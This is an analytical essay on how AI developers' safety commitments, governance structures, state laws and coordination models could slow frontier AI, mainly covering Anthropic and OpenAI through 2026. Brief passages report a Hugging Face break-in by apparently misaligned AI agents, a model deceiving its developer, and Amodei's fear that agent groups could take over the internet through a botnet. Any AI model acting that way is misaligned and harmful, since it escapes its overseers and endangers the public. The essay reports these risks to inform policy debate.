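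Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that the company had always been able to revise its commitments and had always warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that it had firmly promised to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

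A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagrees that this was only an impression, arguing that Anthropic could have written that its promise depended on other companies if it had meant that. The critic calls the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Given the wording quoted above, most readers would have understood the promise as the critic did. Karnofsky is right that a careful rival should never have relied on it, but that is a poor defence of a promise meant to influence rivals. The policy had other uses that don't need an unbreakable promise, such as trying out safeguards that governments could later require.

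The argument that pausing alone would make the world less safe is weaker than Anthropic suggests. In Gan's model of a three-developer race, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one developer's restraint lowered the chance of catastrophe even though the other two carried on. Anthropic can reply that it is not an average developer, and that losing its safety research would do more harm than slowing its models would do good. That might be true, but Anthropic is badly placed to judge its own importance.

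In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals, on which it grades its own progress. One goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set this goal in February with a deadline of January 2027, and reported success in October after comparing an automated system with five months of outside attempts. The work is useful, and the deadline may have helped, but missing it would not have held back a model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company now also plans a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

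Since then Anthropic has done more than the policy required. On 30 November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one by six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei said no particular safety problem had prompted the six-week delay. These steps came 11 days after the company's stock market debut, and they are better evidence of its willingness to slow down than anything in the policy. But six weeks may be shorter than Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and no rule required these steps, so Anthropic can reverse them.

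In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". He makes no exception for competitors, but gives no test for when that point has been reached. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would find out in time, or why he would then stop.

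### When a rival's carelessness releases everyone else

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. It recommends safeguards for the whole industry and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

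The least careful developer can set the standard for all of them in this way. Suppose that three companies rate 9, 9 and 4 for precaution, and the two careful ones promise only to stay above the lowest. Both can then drop to 5. If the careless company drops to 2, they can drop to 3, even though their own models are no less dangerous than before. OpenAI's requirement that the overall risk must not rise meaningfully is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the risk has risen, and each small reduction in precaution may look harmless compared with the one before it.

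The argument for such clauses is strongest when the danger is misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever model refuses least, so once an unprotected model is freely available, strict safeguards on a second one prevent few attacks and mostly annoy honest customers. The argument is much weaker when the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control. A poorly controlled model is just as dangerous when a rival has one too, and the second model adds another chance of disaster. A developer could therefore reasonably relax its filters after a rival's release while keeping every precaution against losing control of its own models, but none of these clauses clearly makes that distinction.

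In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. If rivals believed this promise, a careful leader could slow down with less fear that OpenAI would overtake it.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise in its charter. To do so, it would have to decide that a competitor was both close to success and sufficiently committed to safety, and then give up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars based on that judgment. It probably came closest in November 2023, when, according to press reports, its directors approached Amodei about merging the two companies and he declined. But the directors were trying to find a new chief executive in a crisis, not invoking the charter.

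The charter's promise to help the winner could benefit everyone if the winner really is careful, so people who defend competitive clauses are wrong to say that a promise to lose helps nobody. Their objection is stronger against a promise to pause while careless companies carry on, although the careful company would at least stop adding to the danger.

### Anthropic's trust

A developer's promise is more believable when someone else can enforce it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The company warns investors that this may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* This arrangement protects directors who choose to slow down but does not require them to.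 Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the company for neglecting the balance, and those shareholders lose money when it slows down.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more unusual. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. They can't dismiss Amodei themselves, but directors they choose could. Since April 2026 they have also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

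The trust's majority has been weaker than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, describes the board just before the listing. The trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one empty. Amodei, the chief executive, held one of the other three seats and could break ties, so he would have decided any vote that split the trust's three directors from the rest.

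The arrangement since the listing gives the founders a different kind of check. The trust alone chooses three of the seven directors, and other shareholders choose three more in elections where the founders have just over half the votes. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. The founders are expected to control the committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei will sit on it. The trust therefore needs the founders' cooperation to choose a majority of the board.

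Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. The trust's agreement is not public, so it is hard to know how shareholders or others could dissolve the trust.

There is no public account of the trust delaying a model or a training run. Management may have been careful enough to satisfy the trustees, the trustees may have had some influence in private, or they may be unwilling to use their power. Outsiders can't tell which until the trustees oppose Amodei on something expensive.

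### OpenAI's board

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and owed its duty to the company's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Its aim was apparently not to slow development. The staff's threat to leave led to Altman's return, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

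A law firm later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI. According to the company's summary, the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is therefore weak evidence about whether a board would stop a dangerous model. It is much stronger evidence that legal authority over a chief executive is worth little if the staff, the investors and the main business partner all want him back. (Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. It could hardly have delayed a product it didn't know was coming.)

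If Mowshowitz is right about Anthropic's shares, its employees could get the same result by voting with the founders, without threatening a walkout. That power might protect Anthropic from a reckless board, but employees and founders could also use it to override a cautious one.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and finished the restructuring in October 2025, with the business becoming a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Under the agreement with the attorneys general, directors deciding on safety must consider only the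 mission, not the shareholders' profits.

On paper, this committee has more direct power to stop a model than Anthropic's trust does. But at first the boards of the Foundation and the company it oversees had nearly the same members, and there is no clear public record of the committee stopping a release. OpenAI's management appears to have made the decisions to pause in 2026.

### What would make a promise credible

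Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for any claim that somebody can stop a developer. The claim should specify who decides, the date from which the arrangement applies and a number that outsiders can measure, and the developer should have used or tested the stop under independent observation. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead has a date and identifies the officers who decide, but it gives no number for what counts as a significant lead, and nobody has tested it.

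Some promises are also much easier to check than others. According to Gan, an outsider enforcing a limit on monthly risk would have to observe the risk itself, which assessors can only estimate. To enforce a pause in training, the outsider would have to observe whether any computing power still goes into training or improving models. To enforce a delay before a developer uses new models in its own research, the outsider would have to observe which model the researchers are using.

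Anthropic's 14-day wait is a rule that an evaluator with enough access to its systems could confirm. But it is very short compared with the nine-month delay in the AI Futures Project's example of such a rule. A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained would be worth more than either delay, but honest experts could disagree about whether Anthropic had made one.

Outside checks help only if somebody acts on the result. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The reviewers may publish their disagreement, but they can't delay the model. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers first publish who holds which powers, and later sign contracts that let an outsider stop them. With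 the numbers from the start of this section, if a contract made the developer forfeit 7 for breaking its promise, on top of 4 in lost reputation, the developer would lose less by keeping the promise.

Existing penalties are much too small for that. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each breach of the safety framework that state law requires. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. The framework it wrote for California is also separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary.

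A conditional promise can still influence rivals if they know exactly how to meet the condition. Anthropic could, for example, promise to start waiting three months before using its new models for research as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind let the same evaluators confirm that they were doing so too. Under the present wording, those two companies would have to guess what Anthropic considers strong evidence, and their delays might not meet the condition unless xAI and Meta joined them. Naming only two rivals would mean that xAI and Meta didn't have to join, but Anthropic would then have to accept that a third company might overtake it.

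## How one developer can influence law and government

A law would bind xAI and Meta as well, so a careful developer would no longer depend on their promises. The developer would also have a commercial reason to support such a law. Suppose a proposed rule costs $10 million a year to follow, and the careful developer already spends $8 million on the same precautions while its rival spends $2 million. If the rule becomes law, both spend $10 million. The careful developer pays $2 million more, but its rival loses a $6 million cost advantage.

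The careful developer's conduct can also help the law pass. If other companies claim that nobody could follow the rule, legislators can point to a developer that already does. If that developer has published its safety policy, legislators can also copy its wording.

### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Under the bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, test for catastrophic dangers and accept liability for some of the harm their models caused. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, Wiener said the bill "codifies commitments" that the largest AI companies had already made.

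That July, Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it would support the bill only if they amended it. It wrote that it had applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to two product launches and found the burden reasonable for a company able to train such models. Only a developer could offer this kind of evidence. But Anthropic opposed letting the state set standards and sue developers before any harm occurred, because nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best. It wanted each developer to write its own plan, and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

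Wiener accepted many of these changes, so Anthropic did influence the bill, though largely by weakening it. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes him as believing that he had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others". He dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. He also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a standard that courts already use (Calvin, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*). Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* concludes that this change of standard probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable.

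On 21 August, Amodei wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). He thought the burden on companies like his was manageable. OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models (OpenAI, 2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also raised concerns.

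The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, but Newsom vetoed it in September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of what people used them for, when smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Anthropic's evidence did not answer this objection, and Newsom did not claim that companies would be unable to comply.

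This may not have been his only reason. A year later he signed a bill that had the same computing-power threshold and added one for revenue, but imposed much lighter duties.

### What California passed instead

Newsom had asked a group of experts to recommend a new approach, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report. The bill requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on those risks whenever they release a new frontier model. The table compares some of Anthropic's 2024 requests with both bills.

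| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No new agency to set safety standards | Partly: a board remained, and an existing agency took over some powers | Yes |
| Developers decide what their safety plans contain | Partly: they also had to take reasonable care | Yes |
| Liability for a catastrophe depends partly on the quality of the plan | Yes | No new liability for catastrophes |
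| 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | No | Yes, but 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Partly: lighter duties for contractors | Yes |

The resemblance does not prove that legislators took these provisions from Anthropic, since other companies also wanted a lighter law. The evidence is stronger that legislators copied the industry's existing practices. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature states that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice". The law also lets developers meet its reporting duty by putting the required information in a system card.

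Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. It wrote that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier developers already did, and would remove the temptation to cut back on safety disclosures to compete (Anthropic, 2025). The endorsement came late, three days after legislators amended the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The amendments removed independent audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

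The endorsement probably mattered more to Newsom's decision than to the legislature's. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none, so the bill hardly needed Anthropic's support to pass. But the endorsement gave Newsom a leading AI company to point to when trade groups asked for another veto. Those groups included the Chamber of Progress, and Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill* reports that Google and Meta belonged to groups opposing the bill. Newsom's own experts had recommended this approach, however, so he might have signed it anyway.

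In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom, OpenAI's Lehane (2025) proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted by letting the state accept an equivalent or stricter federal standard, but only for reporting incidents.

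By the time SB 53 passed, all the leading American developers had published some kind of framework. The law made it harder for them to abandon or misrepresent these frameworks and added some new duties, such as regularly sending the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. But developers must report most kinds of incident only if somebody is hurt or there is catastrophic damage. They would have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was physically hurt, only if a model had deceived its developer in a way that clearly made a catastrophe more likely.

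SB 53 lets the state fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the larger weakness is that a company can still write a weak framework and follow it. Anthropic had foreseen this in August 2024, when Amodei warned in a letter that if the law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval".

### New York and Illinois

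New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic said the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill much closer to California's law, and she signed it in December. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it while asking for a federal law. It still differed from California's law by giving developers 72 hours to report an incident, the deadline Anthropic had opposed in California.

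NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. (The Springfield Business Journal reports that New York still requires a single audit, but the law firm behind Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds no audit requirement there.)

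Illinois kept its audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, large frontier developers will have to pay an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply. Legislators based much of the rest of the bill on laws in California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Daily Herald reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, and five senators and no House members voted against it.

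TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. Other trade groups argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors or accepted methods. Support from the two developers with the most to audit made those objections less convincing.

The audits also go beyond existing practice, since almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. SB 315 is therefore a better test than SB 53 of whether Anthropic would support a rule that required it to change. But the auditor only has to check whether a developer is following its own framework, not whether the framework is any good, which could encourage developers to write vague commitments. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives the example of a developer that says it "may" ask outside experts for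 advice, which no auditor could find it had failed to do. A developer that promises to complete a particular test every three months, however, could fail its audit by being a week late.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 partly because it was a state law, but by 2026 it was supporting audits in Illinois, which surprised some of its critics. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) explains that the industry had failed to get the federal law it wanted, so OpenAI started lobbying the states for similar laws that could become a national standard. Lehane called this "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026). He wanted states to agree on published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, but not to add many other requirements or take on national security testing.

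OpenAI increased its support for AI regulation after the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 September 2026, it endorsed four California bills, including one on independent risk assessments and one on standards for AI auditors (Nair, 2026). Reuters reported that the company was also calling for mandatory national safety rules. The break-in may explain the timing of this call, but OpenAI had supported Illinois' audits before then.

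Anthropic's support for audits may have put some pressure on OpenAI to accept them. But OpenAI also had its own reasons. It preferred one set of rules to a different set in each state, and it could influence laws more easily by supporting them. There is no public evidence of how much weight it gave to Anthropic's position.

### Money on both sides

Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation, is much smaller than the sums pledged to the other side. *California's newly signed AI law* cites a New York Times report that Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. The full amount may not be spent.

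One of the super PACs, Leading the Future, also received money from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It wants a single national policy instead of separate state laws. In November 2025 it chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. A campaign like this can also influence legislators it doesn't target, because they see what happened to a colleague. Brockman's donation also means that OpenAI's official support for state laws is only part of its leaders' influence on them.

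### When the government pushes back

A developer's attempt to set limits can go badly, as Anthropic's did with the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use.

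Hegseth met Amodei in late February and gave him until the 27th to accept. The Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract, declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it cooperate. Amodei refused. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could assemble scattered data about ordinary people into a detailed picture of their lives.

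On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them up to six months to replace it. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The contract's full value would be about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The label was a bigger threat than losing the contract, because other military contractors might have had to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

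OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Altman said it included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it also allowed all lawful uses. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted the deal had looked opportunistic. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. Anthropic's refusal may have led to stronger wording in OpenAI's contract, but it did not stop the military from finding other suppliers.

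Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the Pentagon's measures, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. But the Pentagon had also relied on a second law, which Anthropic had to challenge before an appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore work with other agencies but was shut out of Pentagon contracts while the litigation continued. Neither court had made a final decision on whether the designation was lawful.

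The federal government has resisted AI laws more generally. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026, two days after Amodei called on the industry to pace itself, Axios reported that Trump had rejected new guardrails and said the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month he signed a voluntary safety accord with Anthropic and five other companies, but it gave regulators no new power.

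### The charge of regulatory capture

LeCun has accused Anthropic of frightening legislators into regulating open models out of existence. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar accusation in October 2025, saying Anthropic had "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Anthropic can sincerely fear AI and still propose rules that suit itself, because it knows its own practices best and believes in them. Legislators depend on developers for technical knowledge, so they may mistake one company's way of working for the only responsible one. Large companies can also spread the cost of complying with rules, such as lawyers, auditors and reports, over billions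 in revenue that smaller competitors don't have. A law requiring developers to monitor how people use their models would also favour companies that sell access to closed models over those that publish open ones.

Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted them from its main requirements. He was right about the law, whose strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model above a very high computing threshold. Smaller companies above that threshold have lighter duties, and most start-ups have none. SB 53 also does not ban open models. In July 2024 Anthropic had asked California to exempt people who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model, a change that mainly helped smaller companies and open-source developers.

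The evidence better supports another version of the charge, that the industry obtained laws too weak to change what it does. California legislators removed audits, cut fines and exempted more companies to satisfy opponents of SB 53, and New York dropped its audit requirement after heavy lobbying. The trade groups that fought these bills deserve more of the blame than Anthropic, which supported the final versions in California and Illinois. But Anthropic's requests in 2024 also made SB 1047 less strict, and its support may help make modest laws look sufficient. OpenAI also has an incentive to present them that way, since Lehane wants states to stop at a short list of requirements.

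The best evidence against regulatory capture would be Anthropic's support for a law that burdened it more than its rivals. Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous models could have that effect if Anthropic had the most capable model, but Congress has not passed such a law.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont's support for limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is probably the best-known case of a leading producer changing its position on regulation. CFCs were used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, and DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont questioned the evidence but promised to stop making CFCs if reputable science showed that they were dangerous. It looked for substitutes but largely gave up around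 1980, when further American regulation seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more for a substitute.

In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support an international limit on CFCs. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, but nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. The regulatory outlook had changed more clearly than the science. A lawsuit had forced the US Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider its rules, and DuPont risked facing American limits that its European competitors could avoid, while an international agreement would bind them too. DuPont also thought it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

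Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chief executive, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later, a large scientific review led by NASA found that the ozone layer had thinned over the northern hemisphere as well. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

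Science therefore explains the timing of DuPont's second decision better than the timing of its first. Expected regulation and the prospect of selling substitutes had already made limits less costly for the company. In a 1997 article, James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued that DuPont used regulation strategically because it stood to gain from a market for more expensive chemicals. DuPont's support weakened the industry's opposition, but the American government was already seeking deeper cuts than the company wanted.

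OpenAI's support for state AI laws looks a little like DuPont's first decision, because it came when some regulation seemed unavoidable and one national standard would suit the company better than many local ones. Anthropic moved earlier and with less pressure from regulators. But DuPont could give up CFCs, which were only about 2% of its sales, and sell customers other refrigerants. Anthropic makes almost all its money from AI models and has no substitute to sell if a law limits how capable they can become.

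## Agreements between developers to limit the pace

Developers could also agree to slow down together without waiting for a law. If they all kept the agreement, no company would fall behind by being careful. But each would be tempted to speed up while the others held back, and without a law nobody could force it to comply.

### When rivals can pace each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies that care only about their own profits. At every moment each company picks a speed between 0, which means pausing, and 1, which means racing. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, between the two. AI is harmless as long as safety knowledge keeps up with the more capable company. Once that company gets ahead, a disaster could end both companies' profits. Pacing means that both companies advance at speed g, level with safety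 knowledge.

A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The danger can grow as AI gets further ahead of safety knowledge, but the results are easiest to follow with a constant hazard, λ. They depend on two boundaries:

1. **Pacing becomes possible** when λ reaches (1 − g)(α − β). This is the extra profit growth the companies would get by racing together instead of pacing. If the hazard is lower than this, pacing can't last, because either company can do better by racing, whatever its rival does.
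2. **Racing stops being stable** when λ exceeds (1 − g)α. This is the growth a leader gives up by slowing to the speed of safety knowledge while its rival races on. Above this boundary, a spell of safety is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead that it loses.

Between the boundaries, either racing or limiting the pace can last, because each company will do whichever it expects the other to do.

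In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The danger in a race is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9, which lies between them, so both patterns are possible. One company starts slightly ahead, and the table shows its expected earnings per unit of initial profit. The first two figures are Fudenberg and Koh's, and the third follows from their formulas.

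| What the leader does | What its rival does after catching up | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races throughout | Never catches up | 0.345 |
| Slows until the rival catches up, then races | Races | 0.340 |
| Slows until the rival catches up, then paces | Paces | 0.370 |

If the leader is sure that its rival will keep racing, it should race too. But it loses little by slowing down if the rival keeps racing, and gains much more if the rival slows down too. On these figures, slowing down is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will do the same.

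This suggests that a company could give its rival a reason to think it would keep to an agreement by slowing down first, publicly and to its own disadvantage. That is an inference from the model, and Fudenberg and Koh do not make it. They write that one company cannot bring about pacing simply by slowing down, since the outcome depends on how its rival responds. The companies in their model also already know each other's strategies, so they don't need signals.

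The model also shows why companies might not agree to limit the pace. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the company behind keeps racing until it draws level, so the leader has to give up its lead. If AI is already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, both companies prefer to race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long loss of growth while existing AI systems remained dangerous. The companies also have to agree that the danger is high enough. A company that estimated the hazard in this example at 0.4 would race whatever the other did.

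Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because companies that kept level with safety knowledge would give up less growth.

The companies keep to the agreed pace because if either speeds up, both will race from then on. This threat is weaker if a company can hide its progress, as developers do when they use a new model internally for months before releasing it. If a company's progress becomes visible only after a delay, L, it can race in secret for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if its rival then races too. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers from the example, the formula implies that pacing lasts only if the delay is no more than about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a company racing in secret would gain a lead of 0.3, three times the leader's advantage at the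 start of the example.

Companies that want to limit each other's pace can therefore gain by letting outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators in the companies for this purpose.

### The calls to slow down

The attempt to reach such an agreement in 2026 began with employees. In July, a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* urged the American government, rather than the signatories' employers, to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI. By mid-September, 1,386 employees of frontier developers had signed it.

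On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the developers themselves to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which worried him because a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

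He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thought that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His argument for waiting until 2026 is reasonable with regard to the experiments, but waiting also means that developers would start slowing down when AI was already helping to build its successors and the leading companies had much more to lose.

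In a second essay that November, Amodei wrote that developers had to slow down as well as steer. He also acknowledged a problem that critics of Anthropic's strategy had long pointed out. Leading the industry helps the company push others to do better, he wrote, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

His September plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who would check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of everyone else. It did not promise to slow down by any particular amount.

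Amodei thinks developers could coordinate to limit the pace without giving up their commercial advantage. That would require trailing companies to slow down before they caught up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they don't slow down early because doing so would make the leader less willing to wait for them.

Altman agreed with Amodei that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Zuckerberg did not endorse the plan, though Meta had delayed one of its own models.

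Only Altman's reply contained a promise that outsiders could check. Musk agreed, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If developers did this, more of their progress would be hidden, which would make pacing harder to sustain. Withholding capabilities would not have prevented the summer's incidents either, since they happened during tests inside the companies.

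The US and Chinese governments, whose support mattered most, were hostile at first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global decisions about the technology.

### What the White House Accord left out

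On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan summarises the four layers of control that each company promised to put in place:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work
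3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They said it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later. But the accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and the companies don't have to publish what the auditors find. It also doesn't cover how fast they may develop AI.

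Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race. A developer still gains as much by reaching the next level a month earlier, so it has no reason to change its speed. The audits could make AI safer, but the developers in his model would again offset part of the gain by speeding up. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 66%, compared with 63% if developers did not speed up. Writing the four layers into law would not change this, because each developer would still choose its own speed.

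Gan also thinks that a voluntary pledge to slow down would fail, since each developer would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful because companies in their model can watch each other and retaliate. Developers in Gan's model choose one speed for the whole period and can't react to cheating, a simplification he lists among the model's limits. If real developers could see one another's progress, a pledge might hold in some cases where Gan expects it to fail.

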